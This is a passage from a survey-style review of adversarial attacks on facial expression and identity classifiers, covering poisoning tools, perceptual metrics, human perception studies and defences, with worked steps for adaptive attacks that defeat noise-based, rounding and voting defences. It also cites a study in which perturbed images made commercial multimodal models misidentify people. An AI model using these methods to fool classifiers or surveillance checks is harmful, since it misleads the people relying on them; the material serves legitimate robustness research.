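Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, examined Fawkes and LowKey, tools that alter photographs before people post them. The tools aim to poison identity recognition, so that a model trained on the altered photographs later fails to recognise the same person in unaltered ones. Anyone can use the tools, so the researchers ran them on public photographs and trained a model to treat the altered and original versions alike. It recognised the tools' users with high accuracy.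 The operator of a recognition system could also wait for a newer model that the tools don't fool. Fawkes appeared in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, an identity model released in March 2021.

Hiding an expression is usually an evasion attack, in which the user alters the picture that the classifier will analyse rather than the pictures it learns from. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that evasion favours the user, because the operator has to commit to a defence first and the user can then adapt to it. The user has this advantage in a live video call, where they could switch to a new pattern, but loses it after posting a photograph, because the operator can keep a copy and analyse it years later with a better classifier. An alteration that works against today's software may therefore give the user a false sense of security.

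Other protections don't depend on fooling a particular model. *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations* (2020) trains an identity system to discard information about expression. Expression recognition from the resulting features became much less accurate, while identity verification got only slightly worse. The method needs the operator's cooperation, which a user trying to evade monitoring is unlikely to have.

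Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people who want protection from identity recognition should push for legislation. California has begun to provide legal protection from expression recognition, through what Santiago calls a statewide ban in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (2026). According to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), the law, AB 1883, forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools that recognise or predict a person's emotional state. It applies whichever classifier an employer uses, but it exempts some industries subject to federal law or contracts, and as a ban on employers it doesn't stop a shop from analysing its customers' expressions.

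## Whether people still see the same expression

Someone who alters their video feed to hide their mood from software usually still wants the other callers to see them smile. If the software labels the altered face as surprised and the other callers also see surprise, the software has read the new picture correctly. Researchers have rarely asked viewers which expression they see after such an edit.

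### When the classifier is right about the new picture

Suppose ten people label the photograph of the smiling woman, and nine choose happiness and one surprise. An attacker then alters her mouth, and the classifier's label changes to surprise. If nine of ten new viewers still choose happiness, the attack has succeeded. If eight of them choose surprise, the classifier is right, and another classifier that still labels the picture happiness is wrong, although a standard robustness test would count it as having resisted the attack. If the viewers split five to five, the picture no longer has a clear correct label.

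Researchers who attack object classifiers usually don't check whether people still see the same object. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) assumed that a small perturbation can't turn a cat into a dog, so they kept the clean picture's label. They also distinguished making a mistake from disagreeing with people, since some facts, such as whether a number is prime, don't depend on anyone's opinion. Expression labels do, and two expressions can look much more alike than a cat and a dog.

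AffectNet's annotators disagreed on about 39% of unedited faces, so asking one new viewer per picture would be a poor test of whether an edit changes the expression people see. A better test would follow FER+, in which ten crowd workers labelled each picture (*Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, 2026). An experimenter could compare the spread of votes before and after an edit, and collect a second round of votes on some unedited pictures to see how much the votes vary by chance.

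Some results from age recognition hint that a perturbation can change how a face looks. In *Simultaneous Adversarial Training*, Liao (2018) attacked networks that sort faces into eight age groups. Changes of up to 64 brightness steps made a network classify a child under three as 60 or over, and the altered face looked older to Liao. Liao also thought that an adult classified as a small child at 32 steps looked younger. These are one researcher's impressions of a few pictures. The perturbations were also very large, whereas 4 steps were enough to cut one network's accuracy from 59.1% to 21.8%.

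### A smaller edit where people look

An attack on the eyes, nose and mouth changes fewer pixels than a whole-image attack, but viewers rely on those pixels to read the expression. Viewers may notice an edit and still see the same expression, as when a smiling person has a sticker on the forehead. A slightly lowered mouth corner may make the smile look weaker without looking like an edit.

Concentrating an attack on part of an image can make it easier to notice. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) gave each pixel its own step size, so an attack could be strong in some places and weak or absent in others. In one example, an attack with an average strength of 43% of the maximum took 14 rounds to reach the chosen label with over 99% certainty, while one with an average strength of 4% took 86 rounds. The extra rounds change the pixels still under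 attack more, producing more visible artefacts.

Göpfert and colleagues directed the attack at complex parts of the picture, where brightness varies a lot within a small area. They showed 35 participants pairs of pictures for five seconds each and asked whether the two were identical. Participants answered "identical" much more often when the attack was in complex areas than when it covered the whole picture. The 80 original photographs showed objects rather than facial expressions.

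The brows, eyelashes and edges of the lips are more complex than the cheeks, so noise should be harder to see on them. But Göpfert and colleagues add the condition that the attack must not create new details that matter to the viewer. A perturbation that darkens the edge of an eyelid or extends the line of the lips could create such details and change the expression people see.

### What SSIM measures

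Many researchers use SSIM instead of asking viewers. It compares two pictures through small overlapping windows, often 11 × 11 pixels. For each window, let μ and μ' be the average brightness before and after the edit, σ and σ' the standard deviations, and cov the covariance, which measures how closely the two patterns rise and fall together. SSIM multiplies three terms:

luminance = (2μμ' + C₁) / (μ² + μ'² + C₁)

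contrast = (2σσ' + C₂) / (σ² + σ'² + C₂)

structure = (cov + C₃) / (σσ' + C₃)

The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. For pixel values from 0 to 255, they are usually about 6.5, 58.5 and 29.3. Each term is 1 for identical windows, and the picture's score is the average over all windows.

The same change can produce very different scores depending on where it is made. In the table, four pixels form one window, and their values are alternately raised and lowered by the same number of steps.

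| Patch | Clean values | SSIM after changes of 2 steps | SSIM after changes of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contrast | (120, 80, 200, 55) | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Smooth skin | (100, 102, 98, 100) | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The first patch is the toy picture from earlier, with the two-step change that made the toy classifier switch from fear to surprise. This change barely lowers SSIM because the patch already has strong contrast. In the smooth patch, changes of 8 steps don't change the average brightness, so the luminance term stays at 1, but contrast falls to 0.71 and structure to 0.59, which gives an SSIM of 0.42 when the three terms are multiplied.

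Averaging over the whole picture hides strong local changes. If 5% of the windows score 0.5 and the rest score 1, the average is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.975.

A mouth 60 pixels wide and 24 high takes up about 3% of a 224-pixel square crop. If an edit lowered the similarity score to 0.3 in the windows covering the mouth, the smile might be gone, but the whole image would still score about 0.98.

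If an edit affects a share f of the windows and the picture scores S, the average inside the edited region is

1 − (1 − S) / f.

When the whole-image SSIM is S = 0.99, the SSIM within the edited region is 0.80 if that region covers 5% of the picture and 0.98 if it covers 42%, roughly the area of Wang's landmark mask. Researchers who report SSIM for a region-focused attack should therefore also report the score inside the mask. Noise on a lip and a change in the lip's position both lower even that score, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

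### Visible changes and changed labels

SSIM is also an unreliable guide to whether people notice an edit. Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal altered faces to fool an identity recognition system, then asked online workers which pictures looked digitally altered (*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, 2021). Each attack was tested with 110 workers, and each picture was classified by the majority answer of 11 workers. The researchers compared these answers with DSSIM, a score based on SSIM that rises as two pictures become less alike.

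| Attack | DSSIM | Majority answer correct | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, ε = 20 | 0.033 | 54% | 99.8% |
| Square, ε = 12 | 0.033 | 71% | 85.8% |
| Square, ε = 16 | 0.052 | 95% | 96.0% |
| NES, ε = 50 | 0.062 | 82% | 100% |

The first two attacks had the same DSSIM, but workers performed close to chance on one and clearly better on the other. NES had a higher DSSIM than the stronger Square attack, yet workers found it harder to detect. The percentages come from samples of about 100 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little. Altered faces with a lot of brightly lit skin seemed easiest to spot, which fits the results of Göpfert and colleagues.

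Other studies of altered faces also asked about picture quality. *Face-Off* (2020) asked groups of 167 and 163 workers how much alteration they would tolerate. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants rated how conspicuous the changes were. Participants gave the originals one of the two worst grades in 7.4% of ratings, so a study that didn't include originals would overstate how often people detect an attack.

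To test whether an altered face still fits its original label, researchers have to ask people which expression it shows. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports a similar test on handwritten digits, in which 349 participants could still recognise the vast majority of altered digits.

### Experiments on human perception

The best experiments on whether adversarial perturbations influence people used pictures of animals, vegetables and everyday objects. Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that imitated the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. They allowed changes of up to 32 brightness steps. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

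For comparison, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount of noise the same but broke its match with the picture. The upside-down perturbation changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation. On pictures of cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with it than with the upside-down version, and 29 of 35 were less accurate with it than on clean pictures.

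In another test, participants chose between two incorrect labels. For example, an image of an aeroplane, perturbed so that the networks would classify it as a dog, might appear with the choices "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the attack's target label more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

Elsayed and colleagues argue that they fooled the viewers rather than changing the true label, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original animal or vegetable. What people see with unlimited time is also a suitable standard for expression recognition, since a driver's passenger or a colleague on a video call usually has longer to look at a face than the 63 milliseconds those viewers had.

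Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report effect sizes for four experiments. The first has the same number of participants as the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, overall and for each pair of labels, so it is probably the same data rather than an independent replication. In the other three, participants had unlimited time to compare two versions of a photograph and decide, for example, which looked more like a cat. The changes were between 2 and 16 brightness steps.

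| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Size of the shift (95% interval) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | Matched and upside-down perturbations, shown briefly | 4–9 points more errors | Cohen's d = 0.66 |
| 2 | 389 | Versions made more and less like the correct label | 3–5 points above chance | Partial η² = 0.29 |
| 3 | 396 | A perturbation towards a wrong label and its mirror image | 5–7 points above chance | Partial η² = 0.26 |
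| 4 | 389 | Perturbations towards two different wrong labels | 5–7 points above chance | Partial η² = 0.25 |

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations. Partial η² is the share of variation that an effect accounts for once other measured factors are set aside. The values here are large because the shift, though small, was consistent. In experiment 4, when the perturbation changed pixels by at most 2 steps, people followed it in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that hadn't been used to create the perturbation.

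People also made few errors when naming the object in a single perturbed picture, even at 16 steps. A perturbation can therefore influence a forced comparison without changing the label people would normally give. If the same is true of expressions, small perturbations should rarely change the label of a face that a clear majority of viewers call happy, but they might decide the label of one that viewers split almost evenly between fear and surprise.

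In a fifth experiment, 396 people judged which picture looked more like the target, and they tended to choose perturbations made on a self-attention network over those made on a convolutional one (d = 0.91). The self-attention perturbations followed edges in the picture more closely. On a face, those edges include the eyelids and lips, so these perturbations may be more likely to change the visible expression.

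Two studies using more obviously artificial pictures reached different conclusions about how closely people's perception matches a network's classifications. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably predict a network's labels for pictures including television-like static and collages of features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and fell almost to chance with better-controlled pictures and answer choices. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from features such as colour. The matched and reversed perturbations in the experiments above guard against some of these problems. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether an attack could change emotional impressions, such as how trustworthy someone looks.

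### The study that used expressions

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, did ask people which expressions they saw. They used a diffusion model to generate faces that a classifier scored as ambiguous between two emotions, such as anger and fear. Each face appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants chose one of six expressions. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 22,450 answers from 66 participants on 1,678 faces, about 13 per face.

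For nearly 80% of the faces, more than 60% of participants' answers were one of the two intended emotions, compared with a third expected from random answers. But these faces include some that most people assigned to just one of the two emotions, so the result doesn't show that 80% were ambiguous to people. The uncertainty of one classifier, DAN, initially correlated only weakly with human uncertainty (a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). Further training on the participants' answers raised the correlation to 0.85.

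These faces were newly generated, so there was no original photograph whose expression could have changed. The study supports the idea that pictures near a classifier's boundary can confuse people too, but it doesn't measure how large an effect an adversarial edit has. No published experiment appears to have measured whether small perturbations of the eyes, nose and mouth change the expression people see.

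An experiment could show each viewer one version of a face: the original, the attacked picture or a control with the perturbation flipped left to right. Because faces are nearly symmetrical, this flip keeps the changes on roughly the same features, whereas an upside-down flip would move changes from the eyes to the mouth. Viewers would choose an expression before saying whether the picture looked altered, so that looking for artefacts didn't distract them. The researcher would count an attack as successful only if the classifier's label changed and the viewers' majority label stayed the same.

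### Multimodal models as judges

Recruiting people to judge the faces is slow, so a researcher might instead ask a multimodal language model, which takes images and answers in text, what expression an adversarially perturbed face shows. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how well these models describe expressions in such faces.

A multimodal model used as a judge might be vulnerable to the same attack as the classifier. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on public image models to make commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, misidentify people. If an expression attack transferred in the same way, the judge would repeat the classifier's mistake.

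*Attention Hijacking* (2026) includes one example in which a model still described contentment and a smile in a manipulated photograph. The attack was meant to force a fixed reply to other questions, not to change the expression, so the example provides little evidence about attacks on the smile itself. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) altered 1,000 celebrity faces in 30 ways each, but with ordinary image changes and style edits rather than adversarial perturbations.

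The closest evidence on mouth cues comes from unaltered pictures. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 3,500 AffectNet faces, 500 for each of seven expressions. Averaged across the seven expressions, GPT-4o correctly labelled 56% of faces with visible teeth and 45% of faces without. A dedicated expression classifier correctly labelled 46% and 39%. The two groups contained different photographs, and faces with visible teeth may have had stronger expressions, so the comparison doesn't prove that teeth caused the difference.

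GPT-4o also rated faces as more positive when it described the eyebrows as raised. Tsangko and colleagues could predict over 70% of the variation in its ratings from the features it reported. This shows that its answers were consistent with one another, but it doesn't show which pixels determined them. Changing the brows or teeth in the same photograph would directly test whether those regions affect its answers, though it might also change the expression people see.

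Models have improved since then. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that judging models by their written answers underestimates them, and that they can exceed the level of agreement among experts on fine-grained facial emotion. Before using such a model as a judge, a researcher could show it clean and perturbed versions of the same faces in separate conversations and compare its answers with those of human viewers.

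## How well defences hold

Defences for expression classifiers either change how the classifier learns and decides, or clean the image before it reaches the classifier. Most reduce the damage from the attacks their designers tried. Few have been tested against adaptive attacks, which are harder to resist because the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

### Training on attacked faces

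Adversarial training adds perturbed faces to the training pictures and keeps their correct labels. It looks for the network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over all training faces, of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem: find the change δ that raises the loss most for the current network. The minimum outside is the trainer's problem: adjust the network so that even this change does little harm. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark for identity recognition, treats the two as alternating stages and uses PGD for the first. Training then runs as follows:

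1. Take a batch of faces and run PGD on each of them, using the network as it stands.
2. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the perturbed faces.
3. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the network has changed.

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training, because each update requires ten backward passes to make the perturbations and one to train the network. Agustin and colleagues avoided this slowdown by using stored FGSM images, but those don't change as the network learns.

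In the toy classifier, fear leads surprise by 0.40, and moving every pixel one step in the worst direction takes 0.25 off that lead. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the smallest lead an attacker can leave is

0.40 − 0.25ε.

At ε = 2 the smallest lead is −0.10, so the label changes to surprise. If training halved the sensitivity to every pixel and left the lead on the clean picture unchanged, the smallest lead at ε = 2 would be 0.15, and no attack within the budget could change the label. At ε = 4 it would be −0.10, so training against one budget does not guarantee protection against a larger one. For a real network, even the protection within the budget is uncertain, because PGD may miss the worst change.

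The formula also assumes that y remains the correct label for every permitted change. An inner attack that could move the corners of the mouth might break this assumption and train the network to classify a neutral face as happy.

### Does attention to the eyes and mouth concentrate the risk?

A 2024 method called facial attention-aware adversarial training focuses training on the regions that show the expression. It reportedly improves performance against PGD by up to 18%. If accuracy under PGD had been 30%, an 18% gain would raise it to 48% if measured in percentage points, or to about 35% if relative.

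Research on general images supports steering a network this way. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024) found that adversarial training can make a network rely on background features causally unrelated to the label. Its remedy, which restores attention to the foreground, made the networks more robust.

Expression classifiers may also be vulnerable to changes in the background. In *Towards secure private and trustworthy human-centric embedded machine learning*, Butt, Qayyum and colleagues (2022) used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to the label. Their classifier depended mainly on the eyes, the creases beside the nostrils, the lips and the jaw, but the background also had a slight influence in all three faces they show. They suggest that an attacker could exploit this by faintly changing some background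 pixels.

But a network that stops using the background might depend more on the face. Whether that helps an attacker who changes only the eyes, nose and mouth depends on the network's absolute sensitivity in those regions, not their share of its total sensitivity. In the table's invented example, the correct label leads by 30 units, and the second and third columns show how much of that lead an attacker can remove with one brightness step.

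| Network | Inside eyes, nose and mouth | Elsewhere | Share inside (R) | Budget needed, whole image | Budget needed, inside only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 4 | 60% | 3.0 steps | 5.0 steps |
| After training, case A | 4 | 1 | 80% | 6.0 steps | 7.5 steps |
| After training, case B | 7 | 0 | 100% | 4.3 steps | 4.3 steps |

In case A, R rises but both the whole-image and region-focused attacks become harder, so the concentration does no harm. In case B, the whole-image attack becomes harder but the region-focused attack becomes easier. Testing with only whole-image PGD would show an improvement in both cases, so the experimenter has to run the attack inside the landmark mask before and after training to tell them apart.

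*SRED*, the driver-monitoring study, gives a reason to worry about case B. It trained three networks (ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0) both in the ordinary way and with guided attention. Perturbations made on attention-masked models were particularly damaging to similarly trained models, as in the MobileNetV2 test on KDEF. Networks that attend to the same places may share weaknesses, which would help an attacker who doesn't have the target model. But this result concerns the models' training, not which pixels the attack could change, so it doesn't give the success rate of an attack confined to the eyes, nose and mouth.

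### A classifier that predicts noise

Dong and colleagues built their Emotion Diffusion Classifier (EmoDC) from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned to make pictures by removing noise. Such a generator predicts the noise in a picture with the help of a text description, and its prediction tends to be better when the description is right. EmoDC uses this to choose a label:

1. Compress the face into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent.
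2. Add random noise of known values to the latent.
3. For each of the seven expressions, give the network a description such as "a photo of a happy facial expression" and let it predict the noise.
4. Choose the expression whose description gave the smallest error.

In symbols, if e is the noise, z the noisy latent and ê(z, c) the prediction for label c, the classifier chooses the c that minimises

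d(c) = average of ‖ê(z, c) − e‖².

Suppose the noise consists of two numbers, (0.5, −1.0). The network predicts (0.4, −0.9) when given the happy description and (0.2, −0.7) when given the surprised one. The squared error is smaller for the happy description (0.02, against 0.18), so the label is happiness.

The average covers different random draws and different noise levels, which Dong and colleagues call timesteps. Using 100 timesteps is more accurate than using one, but much slower.

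Without further training, Stable Diffusion labelled only 26.34% of RAF-DB faces correctly. Ordinary training on faces with correct descriptions raised this to 83.67%. Dong and colleagues then added a penalty for each face whenever the wrong description did nearly as well as the right one:

max(0, d(right) − d(wrong) + 0.01 · d(right)).

The penalty disappears once the wrong description's error is at least 1% larger than the right one's. If the error for happiness is 0.100, for example, the error for a randomly chosen wrong label must be at least 0.101. Because the margin is proportional to the error, easy faces need a smaller gap than hard ones. Accuracy rose to 90.12% with 100 timesteps and to 89.18% with one, a difference of only 0.94 percentage points. A second variant sets the margin using a description that names no expression.

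The researchers attacked the one-timestep version and three strong conventional classifiers. Square and Pixle are black-box attacks. Square tries changes in random square areas and keeps those that help, while Pixle rearranges pixels. APGD had full access to the model and an L2 budget of 0.5. The last column gives the smallest share of originally correct predictions that APGD could have overturned.

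| Classifier, RAF-DB | No attack | Square | Pixle | APGD | Overturned by APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 91.98% | 69.62% | 38.62% | 16.46% | 82% |
| POSTER | 92.05% | 71.15% | 69.78% | 33.83% | 63% |
| POSTER++ | 92.21% | 71.09% | 72.46% | 26.11% | 72% |
| EmoDC, margin from the right label | 89.18% | 82.72% | 87.06% | 72.33% | 19% |
| EmoDC, margin from a label-free description | 87.81% | 82.72% | 84.35% | 65.97% | 25% |

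EmoDC lost about three percentage points of accuracy on clean faces but had more than twice POSTER's accuracy under APGD. Dong and colleagues attribute its resilience to the fact that a generator has to account for the whole face, which gives it less opportunity to rely on a few accidental cues. The added noise may also mask part of a faint perturbation.

The researchers attacked only the versions trained with the extra penalty, so the results don't separate the effect of the diffusion model from that of the penalty. They also didn't include a conventional classifier with adversarial training, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

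With ordinary image damage, EmoDC's advantage over other models depends on the type of damage. Under heavy random noise (a standard deviation of 50 brightness steps), the better EmoDC variant scored 84.19%, against 70.70% for APViT and 35.72% for POSTER++. Under the strongest blur, it scored 76.50%, slightly below the two POSTER models at about 78%.

### How hard did the attacks try?

The Square attack had only 50 queries per picture, while AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, normally gives it 5,000. Dong and colleagues also don't state how much Square could change each picture, so the 82.72% mainly shows that EmoDC withstands a very short search.

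APGD is a stronger attack, but EmoDC's random noise can interfere with it. If the classifier draws new noise each time, the gradient for the same picture changes from one draw to the next. For one pixel, four draws might give gradients of +3, −2, +2 and −1. The average is +0.5, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but two of the four draws have the opposite sign.

An adaptive attack would average over K draws before each step:

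g = (1/K) Σₖ ∇J(x, eₖ).

Averaging the gradient over sixteen noise draws reduces its random part to about a quarter of what it is with one draw. Averaging matters even more for APGD than for PGD. Because the noise changes each time, the loss can fall by chance and make APGD shorten its step too early, and the "best" image it returns to may have had a high loss only because of the noise drawn.

Dong and colleagues don't report any such averaging, or whether they kept the noise fixed during the attack. Fixed noise would give APGD steady gradients, but the perturbation might work only for that noise. A fair test would make the perturbation with one set of noise draws and measure accuracy with another.

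The way the program converts errors into scores may also have weakened the attack. Suppose the right label has an error of 0.100 and the other six have 0.101. If the program negates each error and applies softmax, the right label gets 14.30% and each of the others 14.28%. The cross-entropy gradient then pushes towards all six wrong labels almost equally, although the attacker needs only one. A loss that compares the right label with the highest-scoring wrong label would avoid this problem.

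A better test is feasible. One evaluation of EmoDC takes 29.5 milliseconds, so the forward passes for an attack with 100 steps and 16 noise draws per step would take about 47 seconds per face, or under seven hours for 500 faces on one graphics card. The backward passes would add to that time. Until somebody runs such an attack, 72.33% is only an upper limit on EmoDC's accuracy under the best attack of that size.

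EmoDC is also expensive to run. The table gives times on the same type of graphics card, an RTX 4090.

| Classifier | Training, GPU hours | Time per picture | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 0.8 | 7.8 ms | 128 |
| POSTER | 4.6 | 14.7 ms | 68 |
| POSTER++ | 2.5 | 5.2 ms | 192 |
| EmoDC, 1 timestep | 8.6 | 29.5 ms | 34 |
| EmoDC, 10 timesteps | 8.6 | 143.0 ms | 7 |

The fast version processes 34 images per second on a powerful graphics card, which is enough for ordinary video, but it would probably be too slow on a small computer in a car. The ten-timestep version is nearly five times slower and only 0.65 percentage points more accurate on clean RAF-DB faces.

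### Voting by parts of the face

In *Lateralized Approach for Robustness Against Attacks in Emotion Categorization from Images*, Shehu, Siddique and colleagues (2021) divided the work among several networks so that an attack on one view of the face would leave the others intact. HEM_Net also relies on voting, but its three networks all receive the same image, whereas the lateralized system uses separate crops defined by dlib's landmarks.

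The system decides in two stages:

1. Five VGG19 networks classify the face, jaw, eyes, mouth and nose, and the system adds up their probabilities for each expression. A sixth VGG19 classifies the whole picture.
2. If the parts and the whole favour the same expression, the system reports it and stops.
3. If they disagree, six rule-based classifiers join in. Five use the directions of edges in the crops, and the sixth uses the distance of each landmark from the tip of the nose. The system combines their answers with the earlier ones.

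Shehu and colleagues tested three versions on CK+. One used all five parts, one used the mouth, jaw and face, and one used the eyes, nose and mouth. They used three attacks. The first was DeepFool, which repeatedly looks for a small change that moves the picture across the boundary to another label. The second put a picture of sunglasses over the eyes, and the third combined the two.

| Attack | VGG19 alone | All five parts | Mouth, jaw and face | Eyes, nose and mouth |
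|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.86% | 98.86% | 98.86% | 99.14% |
| DeepFool, one round | 73.71% | 88.00% | 86.86% | 73.71% |
| Sunglasses | 36.57% | 75.43% | 87.43% | 59.71% |
| Both | 15.43% | 49.28% | 51.14% | 47.14% |

The researchers summarise these results as falls of 10.86–47.72 percentage points for their system and 25.15–83.43 for VGG19. The first range combines two versions of the system, with a fall of 10.86 points for the version with all five parts and 47.72 for the one with the mouth, jaw and face. The paper's text also gives 34.29% for the eyes, nose and mouth under both attacks, but its table gives 47.14%.

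The version with the eyes, nose and mouth resisted DeepFool no better than VGG19 did, while the two versions that included the jaw and the whole face lost about half as much accuracy. This fits the worry about concentrating a classifier on a few features, but the evidence is weak because DeepFool could change the whole picture and the accuracy of the eyes, nose and mouth version varied considerably.

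None of the three attacks was a strong test of the system. DeepFool normally continues until the label changes, but Shehu and colleagues stopped it after one round, and VGG19 still labelled almost three quarters of the pictures correctly. Sunglasses are ordinary occlusion. They cover the eyes, one of the three parts in the eyes, nose and mouth version, but leave the mouth and jaw visible, so a mask over the mouth might have reversed the ranking.

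The clean accuracy may be inflated too. The researchers randomly split 3,368 frames from the CK+ videos into training and test sets, so nearly identical frames from the same video could appear in both.

In one example, the system correctly classified a happy face after both attacks, but the result depended on how it combined the networks' scores. The whole-picture network gave 99.90% to disgust. The mouth network gave 99.68% to happiness, the nose network 99.99% to disgust, and the eye network 44.68% to happiness and 5.41% to disgust. Added together, the scores from the three part networks favoured happiness over disgust by 144 to 105. The system then compared the winner among the parts with the winner for the whole picture, and eventually chose happiness. If it had simply added up all the first-stage scores, disgust would have led by 205 to 144.

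An attacker who knew the design could try to bypass the rule-based classifiers in the second stage. These run only when the parts and the whole disagree, so the attacker would need to push both towards the same wrong label. The first stage consists entirely of neural networks, so PGD could follow the gradient of their combined losses. Shehu and colleagues didn't test this attack, or any computed attack confined to the eyes, nose and mouth.

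### Landmark positions instead of pixels

In *An Adversarial Attacks Resistance-based Approach to Emotion Recognition from Images*, Shehu, Browne and Eisenbarth (2020) proposed a classifier that takes only the positions of facial landmarks as input, not pixel values. If a perturbation changes the brightness of the skin but the landmark detector still finds the landmarks in the same places, the classifier's input does not change.

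Using landmarks protects a classifier only while the landmark detector is accurate, and attacks such as Landmark Breaker can mislead neural detectors. An attack computed on a pixel classifier is therefore a poor test of a landmark classifier's robustness. An adaptive attack would choose landmark errors that cause the desired label, then compute a perturbation that makes the detector produce them. Because dlib's detector doesn't provide useful gradients, the attacker would have to search for that perturbation using only the detector's outputs.

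Landmarks also discard information. In the part-and-whole system, the sixth rule-based classifier receives only distances from the tip of the nose. In a smile, a mouth corner 30 pixels to the left of the nose tip and 30 below it might move 6 pixels outwards and 8 upwards. Its distance from the nose tip would barely change, from 42.4 to 42.2 pixels. Other landmarks may still reveal the smile, but removing information to hinder an attacker may also remove some that the classifier needs.

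Shehu's thesis, *Emotion Detection and its Effect on Decision-making*, reports that a hybrid method lost less than 26% under attack, while various other methods lost more than 67%. The thesis attributes this robustness to using expression-related features and combining parts of the face with the whole. Such a comparison favours the landmark method if the landmark detector is not attacked too.

### Rounding and restoring the picture

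Input quantization rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. With one bit there are two levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1, values below 0.5 become 0 and values above it become 1. A perturbation that moves a pixel from 0.18 to 0.19 disappears, because both values become 0.

Butt and colleagues tested this on AffectNet faces with a small model designed for phones and other devices with little computing power. The model scored about 96% on unaltered pictures, far above the 68% that the best classifiers reach on the usual AffectNet test. The pictures or labels must therefore have differed from those in that test, or the training and test pictures may have overlapped. This makes the defence easier to judge by how much accuracy changed than by the scores themselves.

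One-bit pictures look very different from the photographs in the training set, and accuracy on them was only 37%. Adding rounded pictures to the training set raised that to 66%, and raised accuracy on two-bit pictures from 64% to 84%. It also lowered accuracy on unrounded pictures by about five percentage points.

When the pictures were not rounded, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack each reduced the accuracy of the retrained models from about 91% to 0%. Compressing the models to save memory made no difference. With rounded pictures, accuracy under PGD averaged about 50%. Coarser rounding made the models more resistant to perturbations but less accurate on clean pictures.

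Rounding can remove the perturbation and also deprive an attack of a useful gradient. A tiny change to most pixels doesn't alter the rounded picture, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. An adaptive attacker can get around this by rounding normally when computing the label and ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The attacker would also concentrate on values near the threshold. With ε = 8 brightness steps and pixel values spread evenly over the range, about 6% of values are close enough to cross the threshold and switch between 0 and 1. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, that is about 9,400 values.

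The 50% may therefore be too optimistic if the attacks did not account for the rounding. Butt and colleagues used a software library's standard implementations of all three attacks.

Accuracy on one-bit pictures also fell much further for faces with dark skin than for faces with light skin, and further for male faces than for female faces. Butt and colleagues suggest that lower contrast caused the difference between skin tones. If an eyelid has a brightness of 0.30 and the skin beside it 0.42, both round to 0 and the edge vanishes. On a lighter face, values of 0.45 and 0.65 round to 0 and 1, so the edge remains. The researchers caution that lighting and background may also have contributed.

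Another defence, from 2025, cleans the picture with a face-restoration network. The network learns to turn damaged faces into clean ones, so it can replace the attack's faint pattern with ordinary skin. If r is the restoration network and F the classifier, the system labels an image x as F(r(x)). An attack computed on F alone may fail because r removes it. But if r is a neural network, the attacker can compute the gradient through r and F together.

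Restoration can also change the expression. The network fills in a likely face, so it may smooth away a faint frown or turn an ambiguous mouth into a smile. The restored picture can then look convincing but show the wrong expression. A geometric attack that moves the corners of the mouth smoothly also leaves no obvious damage to repair. A test of restoration should measure both the classifier's accuracy and whether people see the same expression before and after restoration.

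### Attacks that know the defence

Butt and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks have made most defences completely ineffective. They say only adversarial training and certified defences work reliably. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a given size limit can alter the label the classifier gives a particular picture. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work on certifiably robust diffusion classifiers but give no such proof for EmoDC.

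The table shows how far the tests on expression classifiers went.

| Defence | Attacks tried | Adapted to the defence | Confined to the eyes, nose and mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoDC | Square, Pixle, APGD | None reported | No |
| Part-and-whole voting | One round of DeepFool, sunglasses, both | No | Only the sunglasses, which nobody computed |
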